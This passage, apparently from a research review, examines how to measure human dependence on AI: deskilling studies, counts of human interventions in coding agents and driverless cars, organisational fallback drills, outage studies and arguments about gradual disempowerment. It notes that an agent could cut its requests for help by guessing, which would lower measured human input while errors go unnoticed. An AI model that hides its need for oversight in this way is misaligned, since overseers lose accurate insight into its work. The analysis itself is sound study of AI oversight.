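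The evidence on older adults is weaker than its size suggests. People in early mental decline may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern even if computers did nothing for the mind. The evidence also concerns general mental decline, and someone can stay sharp but forget how to read a map. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Dahmani and Bohbot in which people who habitually used satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years, but that study did not randomly assign people to use navigation either.

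The calculator studies are more relevant because they tested the skill that the tool replaces. But they took place in classrooms, where teachers could keep teaching arithmetic. They show that students can still learn while using a calculator if someone makes sure they do, which is consistent with the result for Bastani and colleagues' guided tutor. The studies are weaker evidence about adults who use a tool for years without anyone setting them exercises.

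Some skills, such as long division or reciting long poems from memory, can also fade without much harm. But a doctor still has to notice when a tool has missed something.

Margondai and colleagues consider it an open question whether generative AI will follow the same pattern. Earlier tools mostly took over storage and calculation, while a chatbot can compose the whole argument. They regard this as a hypothesis with early and limited support. A much-publicised study by Kosmyna and others found that 83% of chatbot users could not accurately quote from an essay they had just written. This adds little support because the study had 54 participants, a later comment identified problems in its analysis, and forgetting one essay's wording is different from losing the ability to write.

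### How long any loss lasts

Most of these studies tested people within minutes of their last use of AI.

| Study | Time from use of AI to unaided work | Group without AI for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | None, since AI use continued on other days | No |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Four to six months on average | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | Same 90-minute session | Yes, randomised |
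| Shen and Tamkin | Immediate | Yes, randomised |
| Liu, Christian and colleagues | Immediate | Yes, randomised |
| Wu and colleagues | A short break | Yes, randomised |
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | None, since AI stopped only during outages | Yes, not randomised |

The randomised experiments can show that AI caused a difference, but not that the difference lasted. A student who copied answers might catch up by doing a few problems the next day. Pedersen and colleagues waited much longer, but without a comparison group they can't rule out that other changes hid a loss. Liu, Christian and colleagues mention a 2025 trial by Barcaui that found lasting losses after undergraduates used AI for coursework. The trial tested how much of the material they retained, so the losses are closer to missed learning than to the loss of an established skill.

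To show lasting deskilling, researchers would have to start with people who already have the skill, randomly assign some of them to use AI for several months, and test everyone without it at the end and again some weeks later. They should also record how much practice people need to regain their old level. A doctor who recovers after 20 examinations has lost little if the hospital can plan for working without AI, but a pilot whose automation fails in flight has no time to practise.

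Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which everyone works both with and without AI, in random order. These trials need fewer people because each person serves as their own comparison, and they work well for effects that wear off quickly. But if AI causes a lasting loss of skill, people who use it first will carry that loss into their months without it, and the difference between the two periods will understate the loss. A trial that keeps the two groups separate avoids this, provided that the people assigned to work without AI actually do so for months.

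## Counting how much human input machines still need

Researchers record how much help people give a machine as it works, then use that to try to estimate the human input rate, which is how much help the machine needs for each unit of work. They can seldom do the reverse of a removal test, which takes the machine away to see how well people manage. If they took the people away instead, a car might crash or a program might delete something important.

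The rate can be expressed in several units, each with its own weakness.

| Unit | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Interventions per task | Counts a one-word answer the same as an hour of repairs |
| Human minutes per unit of output | Hard to record, because people often help in short bursts between other jobs |
| Time between human contacts | Gets shorter when the machine speeds up, even if it needs as much help as before |
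| People per machine | Includes people who are waiting for something to go wrong |

These units can move in opposite directions. Suppose an AI agent asks two questions per task, and each takes a person three minutes to answer. If a new version asks one harder question that takes ten minutes, interventions per task halve, but human time rises from 6 minutes to 10. Or suppose an agent works on a task for an hour and stops once, halfway through, for an answer. If a faster version finishes in 20 minutes and still stops once halfway through, the time between contacts falls from 30 minutes to 10, although the agent needs the same amount of help.

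Minutes of human work are usually the most informative unit, since employers pay for people's time. But intervention counts are easier to publish because software can log them automatically.

All of these units measure how much help people give, which may be more or less than the machine needs. A falling rate is therefore evidence that the machine needs less help only if the finished work is at least as good as before.

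### Anthropic's study of coding agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) provides some of the most detailed public figures. Anthropic makes Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs, and can follow whole sessions of its use. Among the company's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

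People were apparently getting better results with less effort. But the amount of work in a session can vary, and the success figure covers only the hardest of four difficulty levels, while the intervention figure is an average per session. An AI company's staff may also be unusually good at using its product.

Among users in general, Anthropic compared beginners with people who had used the agent more.

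| | Beginners | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops because it has finished, has a question or has been interrupted. In the approval figures, beginners have fewer than 50 sessions and experienced users have about 750. The 5% interruption figure is for people with around ten sessions.

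Experienced users approve fewer actions in advance than beginners but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic explains this as a different way of supervising. A beginner who approves each action in advance has little reason to interrupt later, while an experienced user lets the agent run and stops it when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, in 32% of cases, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical information. Users who had stopped supervising would not do this, so the rise in interruptions is evidence for Anthropic's explanation.

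This is not strong evidence, though. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. If they also let the agent work longer at a time, they have more opportunity to interrupt each turn, so the share of interrupted turns could rise even if they watched less closely. The experienced group is also unusual. The approval figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. They may have been more willing than most to let the agent run from the start.

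The data also omit interruptions that people should have made but didn't. Users let about nine in ten turns run without interruption, and a log can't show how often they were paying attention during those turns. Judging whether they checked enough requires a standard for how much checking the work needed, as does any claim of complacency.

Anthropic also measured how long turns lasted. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed near 45 seconds, so the 45-minute figure is very misleading as a description of ordinary use. The longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious projects contributed, as well as better models. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of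 users was doubling.

The agent also stops to ask for human input, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 12% it needed a password or other access. A company could reduce such questions by training the agent to guess, which would lower the human input rate even if the guesses were wrong.

### Newer figures and a new default

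Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each instruction led to about ten actions by the agent. Anthropic used a model to list the main decisions in each session and label who made them. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

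How much human input the agent needs depends partly on the user's expertise. One instruction from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while one from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Novices were also more likely to give up. When sessions ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions failed with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% of everyone else's. An abandoned session may take very little human input, so researchers should divide human input by tasks completed, not tasks attempted.

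The analysis covers only interactive sessions, in which someone is there to give instructions. Anthropic notes that non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. That use includes the work most likely to need few instructions, so the figures probably overstate how much direction Claude Code gets on average across all uses.

Counts of approvals have become harder to compare over time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of its plans. In August 2026, the company changed the default for new sessions on most individual and team subscriptions, so that an automatic check, rather than the user, reviews each action. Approvals per task should have dropped sharply after that, even if the agent was no better at its work. The drop would save human effort, but much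 of that effort had probably been adding little, since rejecting one plan may contribute more to a project than approving many commands.

### When the mix of tasks changes

People tend to give better machines harder work, which can make the average misleading. Suppose a company divides an agent's tasks into easy and hard ones.

| | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions per easy task | 0.10 | 0.05 |
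| Interventions per hard task | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Share of tasks that are hard | 10% | 50% |
| Average interventions per task | 0.19 | 0.325 |

The averages are:

year one: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.19

year two: 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.325

The agent needs half as much help with easy tasks and 40% less with hard ones, but the average help per task has risen by 71%. A manager who saw only the average would conclude that the agent had got worse.

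Applying both years' rates to the same mix of tasks corrects for this. With year one's mix, the year-two agent would need 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.105 interventions per task, 45% fewer than the year-one agent. With year two's mix, the average would have fallen from 0.55 to 0.325, or by 41%. Interventions fall with either mix, and the percentages differ slightly because the agent improved more on easy tasks.

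The mix of tasks can also make a machine look better than it is. If the agent had not improved but the company had given it so many extra easy tasks that only 1% were hard, the average would have fallen from 0.19 to about 0.11.

Over the seven months that Anthropic studied, fixing broken code fell from 33% of Claude Code sessions to 19%, while writing documents and analysing data together grew from about 10% to 20%. Anthropic also estimates, from the prices of similar freelance jobs, that the average session's work became 27% more valuable. The shift away from fixing code would lower the average number of interventions if that work takes more human help than writing documents, while the rise in value would increase it if more valuable tasks are harder. Changes in the tasks may also have affected the fall from 5.4 to 3.3 among Anthropic's staff, and a breakdown by difficulty would help to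 show whether they did.

Even that might not be enough, because people's idea of a hard task changes as machines improve. A company can avoid this by giving each new version of the agent the same tasks, with people helping only when it can't continue or makes a mistake.

### Why task length is a different measure

The research organisation METR estimates the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. People often cite its results as evidence of how independent machines have become. Anthropic's February study cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model runs or how long it can go without help.

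METR's tests measure how difficult a task a model can finish without human help, while the human input rate measures how much human help a given set of work requires. A model could improve on METR's measure without reducing the time people spend on its work.

Suppose a model succeeds at half of the tasks that would take a person five hours. If a person spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures by hand, each task takes an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 hours of human time. A better model then succeeds at half of ten-hour tasks. If people switch to those and spend an hour checking each result, each task takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 hours of human time. In both cases, people spend three hours for every five hours' worth of work.

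People could save far more time by giving the first model shorter tasks. If it succeeds at 96% of one-hour tasks, each task takes six minutes to check, and a person spends an hour redoing each failed one, then five tasks require an average of 5 × (0.1 + 0.04 × 1) = 0.7 hours of human time, or 42 minutes. The amount of human input depends heavily on how often the machine fails and how quickly someone can detect a failure. A 50% success rate is far too low for most work that nobody checks.

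### Self-driving cars and their remote helpers

For years, companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report disengagements, occasions when a person or the system itself switches the automation off. The number of disengagements per mile reflects the driver's choices as well as how much human input the car needs. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's driver-assistance systems. They often took over because they expected the car to make a mistake, and nobody can know how many of those mistakes it would have made. Others took over because they enjoyed driving, had a nervous passenger or were in a hurry. Disengagements could therefore fall because the car drives better, or because its drivers have become more patient or less watchful.

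A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take over, so the nearest equivalent is the remote staff who advise the car when it signals for help. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that each week gave more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles.

That is about 43 cars per person. With 70 people on duty at all times, the staff work 11,760 hours a week, or less than 1.8 minutes per ride. If the cars averaged 20 mph, human drivers would have needed about 200,000 hours to cover the same distance, so the remote staff worked about 6% as many hours as drivers would have. The share spent helping must be lower, because the staff also wait for requests.

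The figure leaves out most of the other people who keep the service running. In a letter to the US Senate, Waymo described its remote staff as a small part of the fleet's workforce, which also includes mechanics, electricians, depot staff and professional drivers who test the technology. Ordinary taxis need mechanics too, so only some of this work is extra.

How often the cars request help would be more informative than staff numbers, but all seven companies that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, according to the office's report *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen considerably and that its cars resolved the vast majority of them before anyone answered, but it gave no numbers. May Mobility, another of the seven, argued that companies' figures would not be comparable. This is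 a fair objection to ranking the companies, since a car that requests help as a precaution will do so more often than one that requests it only when stuck, but it is a poor reason for a company not to publish its own figures over time.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless lorries, wrote in its reply that if nobody answers a request, the lorry will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway. The lorry may not need a person to avoid a crash, but stopping there leaves the delivery unfinished. Figures for human input would be more useful if they distinguished help needed for safety from help needed to finish the job.

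Remote help can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a National Transportation Safety Board investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. A count of interventions would not distinguish this mistake from good advice.

A car may also need help without sending a request for it. Suppose several driverless taxis drive into a stretch of freeway closed for construction. The police have to stop them, and officials then ban the company's cars from freeways.

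The police and the officials also provide human input, but a ratio of remote staff to cars would not include them. If freeway rides need more help than city rides, the ban on freeway rides could improve the company's figures by lowering the average amount of help, as in the task-mix example, although the cars would be no better at driving.

### A proof with almost no human mathematics

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. They took 11 days and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that human mathematical input was limited to occasional instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as a request to finish a particular theorem soon. The number of human interventions per theorem was therefore close to zero.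 According to the company's timeline, *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics and no Lean apart from a one-line statement of the theorem.

This was possible largely because checking took little human time. A person who receives a long report from an agent has to read it to find the mistakes, whereas Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. People still had to check that the one-line statement expressed the right theorem, and a program helped by comparing it with the version in Lean's standard library. The agents also reviewed one another's intermediate statements and found several that were false. One false statement passed its first review, but another agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove the statement.

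Those 11 days depended on a lot of human work. The agents followed a published proof by human mathematicians, built on a large library that others had written, and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. Their first attempts failed because they lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after the researchers moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that Peng and colleagues at Columbia University had designed to record which theorems depended on which. Most of the finished proof still needed work before it could be added to the standard library.

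Whether to count such preparation depends on the question. Suppose people spend 10,000 hours building a system and then ten minutes helping with each task. The preparation adds ten hours per task if the system does 1,000 tasks, but only 36 seconds if it does a million. Someone deciding whether to use the system for one more task can ignore the 10,000 hours, but someone asking whether machines could operate without people has to count them, at least while people still have to build the next system.

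Later results suggest that the preparation is shrinking. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the proof with general tools and a shared database. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the newer models formalised the proof in 30 hours, about a ninth of the original 11 days. This measures machine time, which a larger team of agents could reduce while still needing as many human instructions. The use of general tools is better evidence about human input, because it spares people from building a special platform for each project before the agents start.

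### The work that logs leave out

Most work has no automatic checker like Lean, so people have to check it themselves, and the agent's log often misses that checking. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) names three ways of overseeing agents: steering them, monitoring them as they work and auditing the results afterwards. A log will usually record the steering, because the person has to type something. But it may not show that someone watched the agent for an hour, or that a colleague spent the next morning correcting its report.

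In a hypothetical office, a software agent drafts reports, and the office times all the work people do on each one.

| Human minutes per report | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Giving instructions | 6 | 2 |
| Answering the agent's questions | 4 | 0 |
| Reviewing the draft | 20 | 24 |
| Repairing it | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 40 | 42 |

Human input rose slightly with the new version of the agent, because it guesses where the old one asked, and people have to find and correct the wrong guesses. The agent's log would leave out that work and show human input falling from 10 minutes to 2. If a report takes two hours to write by hand, both versions still save a lot of time.

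Training takes human work too. People write example answers, label data and grade a model's output before customers use the model. Like the platform for the Fermat proof, this work is spread over everything the model later does, so it adds little to any one task. The total can still be large, and the work continues as long as companies use people to train new models.

The amount of review and repair a machine's work needs depends on how close it is to acceptable, but a quality score doesn't directly measure how much human time that will take. A report that scores 80 out of 100 might need ten minutes of corrections, or it might rest on a bad idea that forces someone to start again.

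An employer could measure the human input rate by timing how long staff take to bring each draft up to the standard they need, and comparing that with how long they take to do the whole task themselves.

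## Testing whether organisations and societies could do without the machine

Researchers can't measure an organisation's dependence on a machine by adding up individual removal tests, because it depends on staff numbers, time and alternatives as well as skill. A hospital where half the doctors can no longer read scans unaided may manage with the other half. A bank whose clerks all know how to check payments by hand may still have far too few clerks to check a day's payments in a day.

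### Listing, rating and rehearsing

British regulators require financial firms to identify their important services, decide how much disruption to each is tolerable, and show that they can stay within that limit in a severe but plausible scenario. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. A firm would list every AI component behind each service, including those hidden inside purchased software, and rate each on two scales. Criticality is how badly the service would suffer if the component failed. Substitutability is how easily the firm could carry on without it, by switching to another supplier or falling back on staff or fixed rules.

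| | Another supplier or method would do | No workable fallback |
|---|---|---|
| **High criticality** | Tier 2: rehearse the fallback regularly | Tier 1: tell the board, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
| **Low criticality** | Tier 4: ordinary monitoring | Tier 3: keep it from spreading into critical services |

One of Shelby's examples is a firm that replaces its fixed rules for monitoring payments with a machine-learning model. The service is critical, so if the firm has scrapped the rules and has no other method, the model belongs in Tier 1. If the firm keeps the rules up to date and they would work in practice, the model belongs in Tier 2.

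A drill can test whether an organisation's fallback can handle the work. In a hypothetical example, a bank switches off the model that selects payments for staff to review, and leaves it off for a day. The model normally holds 400 payments a day, while the cruder backup rules hold 2,000. Staff can review 600 a day, so the backlog grows by 1,400 a day. If the bank can tolerate 3,000 delayed payments, its fallback lasts just over two days, which is enough for an eight-hour outage but not for the loss of a supplier. The bank would not have learned this by checking only that the rules still ran.

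The bank should also slip some known suspicious payments into the drill to see whether the rules catch them. It needs to do this while the model is running too, because a model can get worse without stopping, which Shelby calls silent degradation. For example, after a supplier changes the model, its answers may still arrive on time but be wrong more often.

Shelby counts a fallback only if it could actually take over. A customer-service chatbot is in Tier 2 while the firm has a call centre that could replace it. If the firm cuts the call centre, it becomes more dependent on the chatbot, even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The ratings are matters of judgement, and Shelby illustrates the method with stylised cases, not results from firms that have used it.

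A fallback that works for one firm may also fail when many firms need it at once. For instance, two AI suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud company, so an outage there could disable both. *AIDA* (Wu, 2026), a registry of 5,868 outages at AI companies and related services, attributes 27% of the AI outages with a known cause to cloud services and other upstream suppliers, though companies gave no cause in 95% of their reports. A firm can't see how many others rely on the same fallback, so a regulator has to collect the lists and compare them.

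### An accounting team without its software

Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied a Finnish IT services firm with almost 1,000 staff that removed a system without any such rehearsal. The firm had used specialised software for more than a decade to account for fixed assets such as buildings and machines. The software spread each asset's cost over the years and filled in the tax forms. In 2015 the firm decided to replace it with a general accounting system that left much of this work to the accountants.

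Several times, the accountants found that they did not know how to calculate or report the figures. They also missed one step altogether, because the old software had automatically allocated certain differences in depreciation and they hadn't known that anyone needed to do it. They had heard the function described as a "luxury feature" that the new package would leave out. Months passed before they noticed that the balance sheets did not match. *What happens when we outsource boring but important work to AI?*, Rinta-Kahila's later account of what is evidently the same case, reports that the company discovered its loss of skill only after a client found errors, and that it had to pay the software's maker to fix them.

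The loss went unnoticed for so long because every check tested the accountants and the software together. The tax office and the auditors had no complaints about the reports, which were correct whether or not the accountants understood them. The software's maker kept up with changes in tax law, so the accountants saw little point in learning about them. One joked that "the software was so perfect" that she didn't need to think about such things. When the company chose a new system, the accountants couldn't list the features they needed because they didn't know everything the old one did. Running both systems side by side for a few months would probably have exposed the missing step.

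This is better evidence of dependence than of deskilling. Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and nobody had tested their skills before the software arrived. One accountant had lost knowledge, but another had never done the work by hand. Even an expert would have needed more time without the software.

The accountants recovered by studying the rules, working out the old software's methods from its past reports, writing manuals, taking courses and buying advice from the software's maker. They could buy that advice because the maker was still in business and had time for them. It might not have been available if all the maker's customers had lost the software in the same month.

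### Outages and bans as experiments

Few organisations will give up a useful system for months for an experiment, and volunteers are becoming harder to find. METR (2026) reported that more programmers were declining to join its latest experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Those who still take part may be those who need it least. An outage or a ban avoids this bias because it affects everyone, including people who would not have volunteered.

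Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023 and allowed it back about four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) studied more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, comparing those in Italy with those in three other countries. Over the first four working days, the ban had no systematic effect on experienced programmers' overall output. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two days, perhaps because they no longer spent time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

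Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal through the whole ban. Code output in Italy fell by 6.4% relative to the other two countries, and programmers' use of languages new to them fell by 8.4%. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to show such effects. A programmer who loses ChatGPT on Monday can still submit code on Tuesday that was nearly finished the week before. The two studies also used different comparison countries and measures of output, so the length of the period may not fully explain their different results.

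Neither study measured dependence on AI in general. GitHub's AI assistant still worked in Italy, and instructions for getting round the ban were easy to find. Programmers also delegated far less to AI in 2023 than they do now.

*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that investors traded fewer shares during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with fresh news. Singapore Management University reports that the decline did not begin until about 30 minutes into an outage, which suggests that investors were using ChatGPT to make sense of news rather than to place trades. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) puts the fall among private investors at 5.6% of trading volume.

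A much larger figure comes from share prices. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI performed about 9% worse during the ban than shares in less exposed companies. Losing a chatbot for four weeks could hardly reduce a company's value that much. Investors were probably also pricing in the risk of a longer ban or stricter rules, so the figure measures more than the companies' losses from the ban itself.

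Wu's study, the newest of these (November 2026), separates two kinds of dependence. It covers people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public blockchain that records both the release of new programs and the trades made by old ones. The table shows activity around outages relative to the usual rate, which is set to 1. The first four rows are for an eight-hour outage at Anthropic or OpenAI, and the last is for outages at any of 17 AI companies.

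| | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts releasing a new trading program, same day | 0.67 | 0.49–0.92 |
| One day later | 0.82 | 0.57–1.17 |
| Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51–0.86 |
| Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90–1.69 |
| Trades exploiting price differences, during the outage | 0.99 | 0.96–1.02 |

Over the four days, about 15% fewer accounts a day released a program. The operators apparently needed AI to write new programs, but not to run existing ones. Their need for AI to write new programs is less certain, because on a second blockchain, Base, some measures fell but releases of new trading programs did not change when Wu counted outages at all the companies. On Ethereum, forced sales of borrowers' collateral, another kind of automated transaction, were also much rarer during outages, and Wu does not explain why.

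A short outage can understate lasting dependence because, for a day, people can answer emails, finish work that is nearly done or switch to a rival service. It can also overstate dependence because people have had no time to adapt and some work that seems lost is only late. If software keeps running during an outage, researchers also learn little about who could repair or replace that software.

An office that lost its AI for good might produce only 5% less on the first day, because staff could turn to other tasks. By the fourth week output might be down 30%, because those tasks had run out. After a year it might be down only 10%, because the office had retrained some staff and hired new people. A study of a one-day outage would report a 5% loss and a study of a month-long ban might report 30%, but the lasting loss would be 10%. The office might never recover if the people who could do the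 training had already retired.

### A model of irreversible dependence

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a mathematical model to ask when dependence becomes permanent. It follows two quantities that range from 0 to 1. H is human capability, and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. The AI's own capability, K, stays fixed. The equations give the rates at which H and D change:

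change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in D = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

In the first equation, people learn at a rate set by α, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn slowly if they have little skill to build on. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill learn a little. People forget at a rate set by β as they delegate. In the second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are (γ) and when others delegate (δ). This can create a loop in which delegation erodes skill, the AI's lead grows, and people delegate still more.

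Park and colleagues simulated 100 people at different values of K. Average capability ended above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but at 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when it was 0.90 and 0.05 when it was 0.95. They therefore put the threshold at about 0.85, and it stayed between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 when they varied the other settings. To estimate K for real systems, they divided an AI's test scores by those of human experts, which gave 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023. If this estimate is taken literally, AI passed the threshold years ago, though they warn that test scores may overstate what AI can do in real work.

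In this model, people are most vulnerable when AI is perfectly reliable, because they never have to practise. With K at 0.9, average capability ended at 0.13 if the AI always worked and 0.35 if it was unavailable a quarter of the time. But vulnerability also depends on how likely people are to lose the AI. If it never fails, the lost skill matters only if people lose access to it for another reason, such as a war, a ban or a price rise. The model also assumes that people do the work themselves during a failure. Wu's traders seem to have put some of their work off instead, and people who wait for the AI to come back get no practice.

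The claim that dependence is irreversible is weaker than it looks. Park and colleagues write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover, and that relearning half of a completely lost skill would take about 2,000 time steps. At their learning rate of 0.05, their own equation gives

ln(102) ÷ (0.05 × 1.01) ≈ 92 steps

The higher figure equals 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.01), which ignores the way learning speeds up as skill returns. With a forgetting rate of 0.05, within the tested range, someone who delegated everything would take about 92 steps to fall from full skill to 1%, which is about as long as relearning would take. People in the model are trapped because they keep delegating for as long as a better AI is available.

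The result also depends on other assumptions: that people get no practice from checking the AI's work, that the AI never teaches them anything, and that they don't foresee the loss or set aside time to prevent it. The headline results are also averages. An average capability of 0.1 could mean that everyone has a tenth of the skill, or that one person in ten has all of it. A society would be much safer in the second case, because it would still have people who can do the work and teach others.

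Calculators are also a problem for the model, because they are better than people at arithmetic and have not caused a collapse. Park and colleagues explain that calculators replace only a narrow skill and that people face little social pressure to adopt them, but the model's two equations contain no term for how broad a skill is.

The model's fit to real data doesn't test the threshold, which Park and colleagues call a hypothesis. They fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation. The equation explained 94.6% of the variation. But the threshold depends on how skill and delegation affect each other, and here the delegation values came from the internet data instead of the model. Scores can also fall for many reasons besides the internet. Park and colleagues took their forgetting rates from studies such as the Polish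 colonoscopy study and the Turkish school experiment, neither of which clearly measured the loss of an established skill.

### If institutions stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence without losing any skills if machines did the same work more cheaply. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People can therefore bargain by threatening to strike, emigrate or refuse to fight. If AI takes over those roles, institutions lose one of their reasons to serve people, but people still need the institutions as much as before.

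This can happen without any AI being hostile, because a company that keeps human workers when its rivals don't may go out of business, and a government may fear falling behind other countries. The effects can also reinforce one another. People who earn less have less influence as customers, and companies that no longer need workers may press for laws that suit them better. By the time people want to reverse the change, they may have lost much of the influence they need to do it.

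One reply is that people will find new work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI coding tools greatly increased the amount of code people wrote but had much less effect on the software they released, because human steps slowed the rest of the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so if AI became 10% cheaper relative to people, producers would use only about 2.5% more AI relative to human effort. At that value, the two are mainly complements, and cheaper AI makes the remaining human work more valuable.

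That estimate is for tools that leave some steps to people, and it could change if AI took over those steps too. Park and colleagues found something similar when they added a second skill to their model. People who used the time they saved to practise the other skill became slightly more capable overall, but only until AI could do both.

Ownership could replace some of the influence people get from working. Shareholders in an AI company receive part of its profits and can vote on how it is run, and a government could hold shares on behalf of everyone. Oil offers a partial precedent, since a government with enough oil revenue has less need to tax its people. Some oil states are harsh dictatorships, but Norway has remained a democracy and saves much of its oil money in a public fund. Norway was already a democracy when it found the oil, which suggests it matters who holds power before the money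 arrives. Ownership is also very unequal at present, and owners need courts and police to enforce their rights.

Law may protect people whom nobody needs as workers. Retired people in rich democracies no longer do paid work, but they vote in large numbers and receive a large share of public spending. This is strong evidence that influence doesn't depend only on being useful to the economy. It is less clear that such rights would survive if almost nobody were needed for work. Today, a leader who wants to ignore an election needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some may refuse. If machines did those jobs, the leader would need far fewer people to cooperate.

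People have also long depended on technologies they couldn't replace. Hardly anyone in a city could grow enough food or make an antibiotic, and few would want to live without these technologies. This is a good reason not to treat dependence as a disaster in itself. But farms, factories and power stations have always needed workers and customers, so the dependence was mutual, and there is little historical evidence about what happens when it becomes one-sided.

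Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone doesn't disempower people, who may still have the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Officials can test whether they still have some of these. For example, a tax authority that uses AI to assess returns could try overturning a batch of the AI's decisions, moving the work to another supplier, and collecting a month's tax on time without the original system.

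## Choosing and testing remedies for over-reliance

A manager who finds that staff keep accepting a machine's mistakes has to work out why before choosing a remedy. Asking a doctor for an answer before showing the machine's advice may help if the doctor tends to accept that advice without much thought. It would do little for an operator looking at another screen, a clerk who loses nothing when an error gets through, or a programmer who can no longer tell good code from bad.

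### Making people think first

Designers can make people think about a decision by asking for their answer before showing the advice, by delaying the advice, or by showing it only on request. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested all three with 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified it correctly in 75% of the meals.

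| Right ingredient chosen | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

People accepted 64% of the wrong suggestions when they saw them immediately and 48% with the forcing designs. Yet accuracy over all the meals rose by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the 19-point improvement in accuracy on those meals should have raised the total by nearly five points. The smaller gain implies that people with the forcing designs did about five points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67%, against 72%), apparently because they rejected more good advice along with the bad.

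Participants also rated these designs as more complex than ordinary advice. According to *Accepting AI's suggestions is harder when you think*, in Communications of the ACM, people disliked the designs, and those who benefited most already tended to reason things through. The designs may therefore be least helpful to the people who most need them. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

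A forcing design can also make users answer questions about the advice. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. One group first had to identify the assumptions behind each plan, and another had to say what would happen if a step changed. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

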